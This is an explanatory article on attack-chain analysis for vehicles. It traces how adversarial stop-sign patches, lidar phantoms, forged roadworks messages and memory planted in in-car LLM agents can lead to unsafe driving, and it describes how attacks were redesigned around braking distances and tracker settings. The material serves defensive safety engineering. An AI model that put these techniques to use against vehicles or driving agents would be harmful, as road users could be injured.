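# Attack-chain analysis for road vehicles: how small distortions become unsafe driving

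## What an attack chain in a vehicle is

An attack chain in a road vehicle is a series of errors that starts with a false input and ends in unsafe driving. Suppose someone has stuck a printed patch on a stop sign at a junction. The software that looks for signs in a self-driving car's camera image misses this one. The software that sets the car's speed therefore does not brake, and the car crosses the stop line at 30 mph while another car comes from the side. The patch causes harm only because the detection error leads to an error in the choice of speed.

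Attack-chain analysis breaks such a sequence into parts. It starts from the *distortion*, a false or altered input or stored item that is often small. Here the distortion is the patch, but it could also be a forged radio message about a closed road or a false note in an in-car assistant's memory. A *stage* is one part of the driving process that receives, changes and passes on information: perception, memory, planning, control or the human driver. A *link* is the claim that an error leaving one stage causes a particular error in the next, for instance that a missed sign leads to a plan without a stop. An *attack chain* is a sequence of links from a distortion to an unsafe outcome, with the conditions and evidence for each link. The conditions matter because a patch that hides a sign at 40 metres may fail at 20, where the car may still have room to stop.

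### From sensor data to motion

Most research on these attacks assumes software built from separate modules, and the stages of a chain correspond to those modules. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, lists perception, localisation, prediction and planning as the main AI components.

Perception begins with detection, in which a neural network marks and labels the objects in a single camera frame. Single frames are unreliable, so a tracker joins detections over time. A typical tracker opens a record for an object after several consecutive frames with a detection and deletes it only after several consecutive frames without one. The rest of the software can therefore still treat a sign as present when the detector misses it in a few frames. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, such as radar and lidar (laser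 ranging).

The vehicle also uses older information. Localisation determines the vehicle's position, often on a stored map. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed its location, however long that takes, which is called spatial memorisation.

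Prediction estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few moments and how fast they will be moving. Planning picks a trajectory, for example to cruise, stop or change lanes. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes. The car then moves, its sensors record a slightly different scene, and the process runs again. This loop matters for attacks because an error in one pass may disappear in the next while there is still time to react.

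Some vehicles do not have these separate modules. An end-to-end system uses one model to map sensor data directly to control actions. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry-grade systems were overwhelmingly modular and that end-to-end designs served only for demonstrations. That description is now dated. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists Openpilot, a production-grade driver-assistance system, among the end-to-end designs. In November 2026, Walford reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the Japanese company TIER IV was planning a hybrid design for Autoware 2.0, the next version of its open-source driving software. An analyst can still describe perception and planning in an end-to-end car as functions rather than separate modules, but there may be no intermediate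 output to inspect, which makes a link between them harder to test.

### Who does the driving

Whether an error affects the vehicle's motion also depends on who is driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sets out the usual scale, which has six levels based on the roles of the human user and the automation. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes them for drivers roughly as follows.

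| Level | Who steers, accelerates and brakes | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver, with at most warnings or momentary interventions | The driver |
| 1 | The driver, with continuous help on either steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | The driver, with continuous help on both | The driver |
| 3 | The system, while engaged | The system; the driver must take over on request |
| 4 | The system, within limited service areas | The system; the occupants are passengers |
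| 5 | The system, on all roads and in all conditions | The system; the occupants are passengers |

A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a single trip. The level also describes the role a person is meant to play. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. If drivers do what their role requires, every attack chain at Levels 0 to 2 has to get past or mislead an attentive human. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it acts only momentarily, but a car at any level may have it, and it can interrupt an attack chain.

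NHTSA tells consumers that Level 3 is not widely available and that they cannot buy Level 4 or 5. Level 4 does exist as a service, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the example.

A car with no driving automation can still contain a capable AI assistant. *From Intent to Action* (2026), a study of voice commands, notes that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have built ChatGPT-based features into their assistants and that BMW has announced similar ones. Such an assistant can operate a vehicle function on request. It can also change what the driver knows or chooses by suggesting a route, giving the speed limit or warning of roadworks. If that information is false, the driver becomes part of the attack chain and makes the dangerous manoeuvre by hand.

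### Agents, a safety check and four chains

In December 2025, *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* by Eslami and Yu extended the idea of an attack chain to agentic vehicles, which are human-driven or automated vehicles with AI agents that keep memory, interpret goals and use tools. They treat the sophistication of the agents and the level of driving automation as separate scales.

The model has two agents. The Personal Agent talks with the user, stores preferences and consults outside services such as navigation. It then describes what the user wants, without specifying any driving actions. The Driving Strategy Agent combines this description with summaries of the scene, traffic conditions and road rules, and proposes driving decisions such as a lane change, a following distance or a route. Neither agent can command the brakes or the steering. In an automated vehicle, each proposal first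 goes to a safety check, which applies fixed rules on collision distances, acceleration, road geometry, traffic law and similar matters. The check approves the proposal, sends it back for revision or substitutes something more cautious. In a human-driven car, the agents mainly give the driver advice and summaries.

Eslami and Yu trace four chains through this arrangement:

- An attacker plants a preference in the Personal Agent's long-term memory. The agent's account of what the user wants drifts, and the Driving Strategy Agent plans for the wrong goal.
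- An attacker with a forged identity sends false traffic or infrastructure messages. The Driving Strategy Agent treats them as authoritative and proposes needless detours or poor manoeuvres.
- A small invented detail, such as a misread speed limit or a road closure that does not exist, enters the Personal Agent's context. Later reasoning steps build on it until the plan is coherent and wrong. This chain needs no attacker, since a language model can invent the detail by itself.
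- A manipulated road sign or a false lidar return produces a consistent but incorrect description of the scene. One of the agents accepts it, and further reasoning compounds the error.

Their central claim is that the safety check will pass the resulting plans, because a false input can be coherent. If *x* is the real situation, *x̂* is the vehicle's estimate of it and *u* is the proposed manoeuvre, then safety requires that *u* stay within the limits given *x*. A check that relies on the vehicle's estimate can only establish that *u* stays within the limits given *x̂*. If a distortion has removed a pedestrian from *x̂*, a plan to drive straight on violates no collision rule. The check also does not examine where a goal came from, and it keeps no record of earlier plans, so it cannot compare this week's driving with last month's.

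How far the claim applies depends on the rule. A cap on acceleration holds whatever the vehicle perceives, so no false road sign will let through a plan that exceeds it. Rules about collisions and speed limits are more vulnerable because they depend on facts about the surroundings. Independent evidence would reduce this vulnerability, and Eslami and Yu themselves recommend comparing sensors with one another, with the map and with earlier moments. A false input would then have to be consistent with everything the vehicle compares it with, which is much harder to achieve than fooling one camera.

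A second limit is that Eslami and Yu's argument makes a better case for misaligned driving than for unsafe driving. A plan can pass the check because it is dangerous only in the real situation, or because it is physically safe but unwanted. The outcomes they describe are mostly of the second kind: detours, excessive caution, and a lasting drift from the user's wishes. Their two small experiments, one with a planted memory and one with false infrastructure information, both ended in lower target speeds. Slow driving can be dangerous, for instance on a fast road with traffic behind, but that is a further link in the chain and needs its own evidence.

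### Component-level and system-level success

An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes one part, such as a sign detector, give a wrong output. It succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole vehicle does, for example by making it cross a stop line. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the system's functional or safety requirements, so an analyst can check a test run against those requirements.

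Shen and colleagues describe two gaps between altering a digital image and altering how a vehicle drives. First, an attacker who can change the image's pixels still has to produce the same change with a physical object on a real road. Second, a wrong output from a detector still has to affect the driving. The missed object may be too far away to matter, or the tracker may keep following it until the detector picks it up again.

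Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed how large the second gap can be in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, which tested published attacks on stop signs. They printed altered signs at full size, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often four detectors missed the sign in each stretch. Then they ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controllers, and deleted its sign detections at those rates. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71 per cent of the time, averaged over distance, but no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

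The reason was the distance at which the detector failed. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one of the attacks, the sign was still detectable in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker never dropped it. The attack had mostly hidden the sign at greater distances, where this made no difference. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking. For one detector at 35 mph, the overall rate of hiding rose only from 41 to 62 per cent, but stop-line violations rose from none of the runs to all of them. The rate of hiding averaged over all distances is therefore a poor predictor of what a car will do.

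Ten runs per speed could easily miss a rare violation, and the count of zero also depended on the simulated vehicle. In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues gave the car gentler braking (a deceleration of 3.4 rather than 6.0 metres per second squared) and a tracker that dropped objects after five missed frames. One of the original attacks, unchanged, then produced violations in half the runs at 35 mph, so an attack's success at the system level depends partly on the vehicle.

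Tests on real cars suggest the same thing, though they are harder to interpret. In the study that identified spatial memorisation, Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The success rate was about 7 per cent, compared with an average of 52 per cent in the original papers. Sign memory may explain much of the difference, but the attackers had built their patches against other detectors, so some patches may have failed to fool the ones in these cars. Researchers who see only the dashboard display cannot easily tell whether an attack failed to fool the detector or fooled it and was then stopped by sign memory.

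An attack chain is a hypothesis until there is evidence for each link. Each link is an empirical claim about a particular vehicle under particular conditions, and if one is false, the chain stops there. Evidence for whole chains is still scarce. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with 9,748 papers from a database search, narrowed them by venue to 1,125, and ended with 21 that dealt closely with attacks on the whole vehicle.

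Eslami and Yu's four chains have uneven support by this standard. For the planted memory, their own test covers the step from a false entry to a changed target speed, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a later survey, cites a separate memory attack, AgentPoison, that worked on an autonomous-driving agent. For the forged message, their infrastructure test covers the step from false information to a lower speed, but not whether an attacker could pass as a trusted sender. They report no experiment on the invented detail or the manipulated sign. All four chains assume that the two agents are cleanly separate. Eslami and Yu concede that real vehicles may blur that boundary, and that agents which react to each other may fail in ways that a one-way chain leaves out. They leave testing cross-layer chains, in simulation and on prototypes, to future work.

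## Fixing the unsafe outcome, the vehicle and the attacker

Before drawing an attack chain, an analyst has to fix the unsafe outcome at its end, the vehicle, and what the attacker can do.

### Starting from the outcome

The analyst starts with the unsafe outcome and works back from it. A usable outcome is one that a roadside camera or a log of speed and position would show: a collision, a crossed stop line, a departure from the lane, hard braking for no good reason, or a stop in moving traffic. Working forward from the distortion has no clear stopping point, because a false speed limit, for example, can affect the route, the arrival time, the following distance and much else, and most of these effects are harmless.

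Safety engineers already work this way. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), requires engineers to define hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, as *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) notes. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous driving likewise starts with deviations in the vehicle's behaviour, then covers causes well beyond broken components, such as errors in the specification or poor interaction with the driver.

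*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that a malfunction can cause harm only within a scene, so a description of the hazard has to include the relevant surroundings. Hard braking is harmless on an empty road but may cause a collision when another car is close behind, so the statement of the outcome should include the following car.

The outcome also needs a threshold, since people disagree about what counts as hard braking. A second international standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. It allows engineers to use physical parameters to define when behaviour is hazardous. For an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping system, it suggests comparing the effect with that of a sideways gust of wind. For braking, an analyst might choose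 a deceleration above 3 metres per second squared with nothing in the car's path. The analyst has to set the threshold before the test, because one chosen afterwards can make almost any run count as a success.

### The running example: a forged roadworks message

An example from one of Eslami and Yu's two experiments can be followed through every stage. An attacker sends a forged message to a car on a road with a limit of 80 km/h. The message appears to come from a roadside transmitter and announces that maintenance work has lowered the limit to 40 km/h. The planner accepts the new limit, and the safety check passes the plan because driving at 40 km/h breaks none of its rules. The car slows down. The driver behind sees an open road and no reason to brake, and may react too late. The unsafe outcome to look for is the car braking harder than the chosen threshold for a limit that does not exist,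 and the car behind hitting it.

Eslami and Yu tested the middle of this sequence with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on four types of road. In one high-speed scenario the target speed fell from roughly 90 to 36 km/h, and in another from 90 to 54. Neither result equals the false limit of 40, so an analyst has to measure the model's response rather than infer it from the message. On a residential road, where the false information concerned "community initiatives", the target fell from 45 to 9 km/h, which is close to stopping in traffic. These are all proposed speeds, and Eslami and Yu report no braking rate or following car.

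The example needs two versions because the vehicle determines which links the attack chain has. The first is a Level 4 car with a safety check. The second is a Level 0 car with an AI assistant that announces the limit and leaves the braking to the driver, with no safety check in between.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains why safety engineering depends so much on the level of automation. The framework supported the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system. Up to Level 2, engineers can cap the force of automatic steering so that the driver can always overpower it, and leave smaller errors for the driver to correct. From Level 3, the driver is only a limited fallback, so safety depends mainly on the components that detect and respond to danger.

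An analyst who moves the roadworks example to a Level 2 car would have to add the driver's attention and the camera that monitors the driver to the chain. In ISO 21448's example of a highway assistant that follows a wrong trajectory, harm also requires that the driver is not paying attention and that the camera fails to detect this.

### Item, asset, damage, threat and path

Carmakers describe attacks in the vocabulary of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which sets out threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A UN regulation makes TARA mandatory for manufacturers and suppliers, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from the standard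 in which an attacker switches off a headlamp. The table shows this example beside the roadworks message.

| Term | Meaning | Headlamp | Roadworks message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One or more components that perform a function at the vehicle level | The headlamp system | The system that sets the car's speed |
| Asset | Something that has value or contributes to value | The signal that switches the lamp on or off | The speed limit the planner uses |
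| Damage scenario | An adverse consequence for a road user, involving a vehicle or its function | The lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree | The car brakes for a false limit and the car behind hits it |
| Threat scenario | A potential cause of an asset's compromise, leading to the damage | A forged signal corrupts the lamp request | A forged message corrupts the speed limit |
| Attack path | The deliberate actions that bring the threat about | Compromises that begin at a Bluetooth connection and spread through the car's computers | The actions that get the car to accept a forged message |

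An attack path consists of what the attacker does. In the roadworks example, it ends when the car accepts the message. Most of the attack chain comes afterwards, as the planner, the safety check, the brakes and the following driver each respond to what they receive. The table combines all these responses into the damage scenario, and an attack-chain analysis has to set them out step by step.

The standard's definition of a road user includes any motorist, so an injury to the driver behind counts as damage even though nobody attacked that driver's car. Systems outside the vehicle are beyond the standard's scope, although analysts may take them into account. A carmaker's TARA can therefore start with a forged message arriving at the car and leave the security of the roadside transmitter to its operator.

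*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) notes that one threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios and that one damage scenario can result from several threats. The false limit might cause a traffic jam instead of a collision, and an imaginary obstacle could cause the same collision. Each combination of threat and damage needs its own chain because the links and the evidence differ.

### Malfunction, limitation or deception

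The applicable safety standard depends on why the vehicle behaved dangerously. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as hardware failures and software faults, and assumes that the intended function is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a pothole at speed. If the specification never required the car to slow down for potholes, this is not a malfunction, and an ISO 26262 analysis will not address it.

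ISO 21448 covers that gap. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the standard's subject as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, which become dangerous in circumstances called triggering conditions. The boundary between the two standards is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector's loss of sensitivity mainly under ISO 26262 and scattering by airborne particles under ISO 21448, but treats a cracked lens that lets in moisture as falling between the two.

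ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate deception. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats but covers the effects of information from roadside infrastructure and other vehicles. The roadworks example therefore falls under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker forged the message, and under ISO 21448 if a contractor forgot to cancel a genuine message after the work ended. The car receives the same false limit in both cases and, other things being equal, responds in the same way, so evidence about the later links applies to both analyses. However, checking the sender's identity would stop only the forgery, whereas comparing the message with the signs the camera detects could catch either problem.

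*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses this overlap by adapting the improvement process of ISO 21448's predecessor to attacks on sensors. The paper's rationale is that studying sensor limitations already includes examining what happens to the vehicle when a sensor performs badly.

When a language model invents a road closure unprompted, the resulting chain fits ISO 21448, which explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. The chain has no attacker and no attack path under ISO/SAE 21434, because that standard defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation.

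Deception still needs its own analysis because an attacker can choose the input and its timing. When engineers identify hazards under ISO 26262, they examine one system and assume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. That is reasonable for random faults, but a forged message can mislead several systems at once, such as the planner and the safety check in the roadworks example.

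### The attacker form

How much choice the attacker has depends on the attacker's powers, which the form below records in five entries. Part of the form resembles an established method for rating how feasible an attack is. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), analysts using that method add up scores for time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. The form is meant to keep the attacker the same from the first link in the chain to the last. Its entries for the roadworks example are assumptions.

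| Entry | Level 4 automated car | Level 0 car with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Access:** which inputs can the attacker alter? | Messages to cars on one stretch of road; nothing inside the car | The same |
| **Knowledge:** what does the attacker know about the system? | That the car acts on roadside speed limits, but not how its planner works | That the assistant announces roadside limits, but not how a given driver will respond |
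| **Attempts:** how often can the attacker try? | Once for each passing car, with many cars a day | The same, though regular drivers may learn to ignore the warning |
| **Persistence:** how long does the distortion last? | Until the car passes the supposed roadworks; nothing stays in memory | Until the driver sees that there are no roadworks; nothing stays in memory |
| **Observation:** what can the attacker see of the result? | Whether the car slows, but not its target speed or the safety check's decision | Whether the car slows, but not whether the driver believed the warning |

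The access entry should record whether the attacker can reach the car's internal parts, because a chain built on one assumption about access can fail under another. Yang and colleagues distinguish a TARA of the whole vehicle, which assumes that attackers have no direct access to those parts, from a TARA of a single function, which may include an attacker connected to a chip's debugging port.

The number of attempts can change the conclusion even when every link in the chain stays the same. Suppose the chain leads to a collision for one car in 200. An attacker with one attempt at a chosen car will almost certainly fail, while one who reaches 1,000 cars a day can expect about five collisions a day. Being able to see the traffic can also change the conclusion, because the attacker can wait for a car with another close behind it.

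### Two scoping errors

Some chains end in an outcome that nobody can observe, such as the "undetected misalignment" in one of Eslami and Yu's four. Two people watching the same journey could disagree about whether the car was misaligned, and no test run could disprove the claim. Their experiments are more precise because they use a numerical target speed. An analyst can fix such an outcome by naming the behaviour and what to compare it with, as in "the car drives at 40 km/h or less for ten seconds on a clear road with a limit of 80".

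The other error is to let the attacker grow stronger from stage to stage. Eslami and Yu consider attackers with very different access. Some alter road signs or forge radio messages from outside the car. One is inside the vehicle's network and falsifies its speed and braking data, and a "stronger adversary" tampers with software updates or the weights of a neural network. Each makes sense separately, but an analyst makes this error by combining them to repair a failing chain. Suppose the car's camera reads a real sign for 80 km/h, which contradicts the forged roadworks message. If the analyst adds that the attacker also suppresses the camera's reading, the attacker now controls part of the car's internal network. Eslami and Yu observe that a compromise there can change braking and steering directly, so the attacker would no longer need the forged message.

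Attackers sometimes gain access as they go. The headlamp attack starts at a Bluetooth connection and ends inside the car, but its attack path lists each compromise as a separate step, so an analyst can ask for evidence of each one. The roadworks form lists no such steps, so its attacker can only send messages from outside the car. If the car gives more weight to the sign for 80 than to the message, the attack chain stops at that point.

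## Perception: whether a false input survives detection and tracking

The forged roadworks message reaches the planner in a form it can use directly. An altered sign, a projected lane marking or a false lidar return has to get through perception first, so an attack chain that starts with one of these depends first on a claim about detection and tracking. The analyst has to specify the error (a missed, falsely detected or misplaced object), the distances at which it must occur, how many consecutive frames it must last, and which sensors must show it.

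### The distances that matter

An attack that hides a stop sign has to work between two limits as the car approaches. The farther limit is the distance at which the detector would first pick up an unaltered sign, since hiding the sign beyond that changes nothing. The nearer limit is the car's stopping distance, which is *v*²/2*a* for a car travelling at speed *v* with a constant deceleration *a*. If the car has not started to brake by then, it will cross the line even if it detects the sign perfectly from that point on.

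| Speed | Stopping distance at 6.0 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

These figures leave out the software's reaction time. Each tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres at 30 mph.

How long the error must last depends on the tracker. Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, opens a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. The attack can therefore succeed if the software never detects the sign four times in a row before the braking point. If a track already exists, the attack has to cause six misses in a row and then keep the sign hidden. A camera running at 20 frames a second records about seven frames while a car at 30 mph covers 5 metres.

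The detector must report an invented object often enough to open a track, so tracking can protect a car from a brief error. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and gives rules for when an error passes from one stage to the next, based on expert judgement rather than measured rates. One rule is that tracking can make an intermittent error continuous, because the tracker fills the gaps. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a similar attack, in which altering a few frames causes a long-lasting tracking failure. Another rule is that a false obstacle causes braking only if it seems close. Placing a phantom within 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult, but a moving phantom farther away may be enough, because the prediction software can extend its path into a collision.

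### The stop-sign experiments of 2023

Some researchers were measuring crashes well before 2023. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on a simulated road, which made a camera-driven car leave its lane or crash. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and straight driving was the hardest. But according to Wang and colleagues, the literature on hiding signs and pedestrians from detectors had reported only detector errors. In their own 2023 study, attacks that hid a stop sign up to 71 per cent of the time caused no violations. This study changed what later researchers felt they had to measure. The small-vehicle experiments described below, for example, cite it as a reason for testing on hardware.

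The 71 per cent figure overstates the effect of altering the sign, because the same calculation gives about 66 per cent for an unaltered sign. The figure is an average over nine stretches of road between 45 and 4 metres from the sign, and YOLOv2, the older detector tested, could not detect even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

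With the car at 30 mph, a newer detector, YOLOv3, still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 20 and 15 metres. A rough calculation shows why that was enough for the tracker. If the detector finds the sign with probability *p* in each of seven frames, the chance of at least four detections in a row is *p*⁴(1 + 3(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 0.904 this is 86 per cent, and including the frames a little farther out raises it slightly. In the simulation, the tracker was tracking the sign in time in all ten runs.

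Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle. They focused on the distances between the braking point and the point where the car could first detect the sign, and accounted for how a sign's apparent size changes as the car approaches. The table compares the original and redesigned attacks, excluding speeds at which the car failed to stop even for a clean sign.

| Detector | Frames with the sign hidden, averaged over distance | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
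|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 25 mph | 0% | 10%, after a further adjustment |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Violations rise by about 70 percentage points on average, compared with 20 points for one design change alone and 28 for the other.

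The YOLOv5 rows show the effect of braking distance most clearly. The redesigned attack hid the sign in 93 per cent of frames between 25 and 20 metres, 47 per cent between 20 and 15, and only 4 per cent between 15 and 10. A car at 35 mph has to start braking in the first stretch, and it always ran the sign. At 25 mph it could start braking as late as the last stretch, and it stopped every time until the researchers adjusted the attack again. At 30 mph the formula above predicts violations in 81 per cent of runs, and they occurred in 80 per cent of the simulated runs. With only ten runs, a match that close is partly luck, but it suggests that an analyst can estimate this link from detection rates near the braking point before running a simulator.

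One weakness of the estimate is that the experiment deleted detections at random, at a fixed rate for each stretch of road. On a real road, neighbouring frames look alike, so detections and misses tend to come in runs. These runs make it easier for a tracker both to acquire a sign and to lose it, and the rate per stretch doesn't show which effect is larger. Anyone repeating the experiment should keep the actual sequence of detections and misses.

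The braking formula also explains much of why an original attack started to work when the brakes were gentler. At 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 35 mph needs 36 metres to stop, and the attack hid the sign completely beyond 35 metres. By the formula, every run should have had a violation, but at most half did, so the simulated car must have had some margin that the formula doesn't include.

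The finding of no violations does not hold for pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. Without any redesign, the pattern led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs. The rate ranged from zero with YOLOv3 at 25 mph to 100 per cent with YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. Redesigning the pattern raised the average to 82 per cent.

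### Newer results on cameras, lidar and fusion

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers more sensors and newer detectors, but much of it still examines only perception. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether conventional trackers can compensate for a detector's errors. They altered the pixels of every frame in simulated drives and paired two detectors with four trackers. Their tracking score combines how well the software finds objects with how consistently it follows each one. With YOLOv3 it fell from 53–56 per cent to 15–17, and with YOLOv4 to 25–27. The trackers coped at first, when there were few false detections, but failed as the number grew.

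That result applies to an attacker who can continuously change the camera's digital output, which normally requires access to the inside of the car. A less demanding attack, which used one fixed pattern for all frames, did less damage. It mostly made the detectors report small birds or chairs, and Wu and colleagues point out that driving software often filters out such objects because it mainly tracks vehicles. They did not measure any effect on driving.

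The number of frames that must be wrong also depends on how the detector itself uses earlier frames. In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) attacked either the latest frame or all frames given to a camera model that combines two moments in time. Average precision for cars, a detection score from 0 to 1, was 0.15 when they attacked only the latest frame and zero when they attacked all frames.

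*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine lidar detectors on recorded scans, adding false points or removing real ones in bursts of 3.2 seconds. One detector, which combines four successive scans, missed the target about 47 per cent of the time after one corrupted scan and about 90 per cent after four. When the next clean scan arrived, the miss rate fell to about 15 per cent, although three of the four scans it was combining were still corrupt. At ten scans a second, this detector largely recovers in a tenth of a second, so an attacker has to keep the distortion going until the car can no longer stop in time.

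The study also found that detectors with higher scores on ordinary data were harder to blind but easier to fool with phantoms. In the hardest phantom test, the basic single-scan detector accepted 32 per cent of the false vehicles, while a stronger one that uses eight scans accepted 54 per cent. The likely reason is a common training method that pastes vehicles from one scan into another, which teaches the detector to accept objects inserted much as a phantom is. The evidence is indirect, since Zhang, Panse and colleagues did not retrain the detectors without that method. They also simulated the lidar interference, and the miss rates count only scans in which the simulated device fired successfully.

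An attack's effect also depends on the traffic scenario. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, an adversarial patch clearly impaired detection when a vehicle passed in the opposite direction but had little effect in right turns. For a camouflage pattern, the two results were reversed. An attack's success rate at this step in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of its rate in another.

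### From wrong images to wrong driving

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove in closed loop on a busy 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. Three attacks affected only the cameras: blur like that which sound waves can cause in a stabilised camera, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that make detectors see ghost objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

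| Blur | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th frame | 18 | 26.13 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights before it got stuck, and Interfuser completed only 9 per cent of the route. Effects that large are hard to attribute to chance. The smaller ones are less certain, because the paper appears to report one run per setting, and a single collision cuts a perfect score from 100 to 60. With the coloured strips, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings. It scored lower with no attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The weaker of two ghost-object attacks hurt Transfuser more when it affected every fourth frame than when it affected every frame, while the stronger one hurt it more when it affected every frame. The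 paper concludes that disturbing the image about twice a second can destabilise driving, but establishing that would require repeated runs, including some with no attack.

The study supports the whole sequence from distorted image to collision, at least for heavy blur, but it does not trace the error through the steps in between. Neither model has a separate tracker whose output an analyst could compare with the detector's. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its added safety controller. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

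In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested small physical robot cars that follow a track with one camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran ten trials of each attack, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack, and measured how far the steering value moved from its normal average. Overriding the steering commands moved it by 0.72, an iterative attack on the image pixels by 0.42, and false lane lines projected onto the floor by 0.27. Delaying or dropping frames moved it by less than 0.1.

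Most of these attacks assume that the attacker already has access to the car's software. Only the projected lines work from outside, so 0.27 is the relevant figure for a roadside attacker. Some of the steering error in the pixel attack may come from delay rather than from the altered pixels, because the robot's own processor had to compute the attack, which cut the frame rate by 68.5 per cent.

The robot's low speed limits what the experiment can show about road vehicles. Losing about three-quarters of the frames barely affected the steering, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second and processing seven or eight frames a second travels only about 27 centimetres between frames. At the same frame rate, a car at 30 mph would travel 1.8 metres. Nguyen and colleagues give no rates for crashes or leaving the track, so the trials show that a distortion can change steering on real hardware, but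 not that the change is dangerous.

### What breaks the link, and what it costs

A more persistent tracker is the simplest obstacle to an attack that hides objects. In the tests with gentler braking, the attack caused violations in half the runs with the settings of Autoware.AI, which drops an object after five misses. With Apollo's limit of six, it caused violations in only two of ten runs, though ten runs are too few to be sure that the settings made the difference. A persistent tracker also keeps false objects for longer. Wang and colleagues tried a setting from the research literature that keeps an object for 40 missed frames. At 20 frames a second, a false object that had opened a track would last two seconds after the attack stopped. Cars that remember a sign until they have passed its location are more persistent still.

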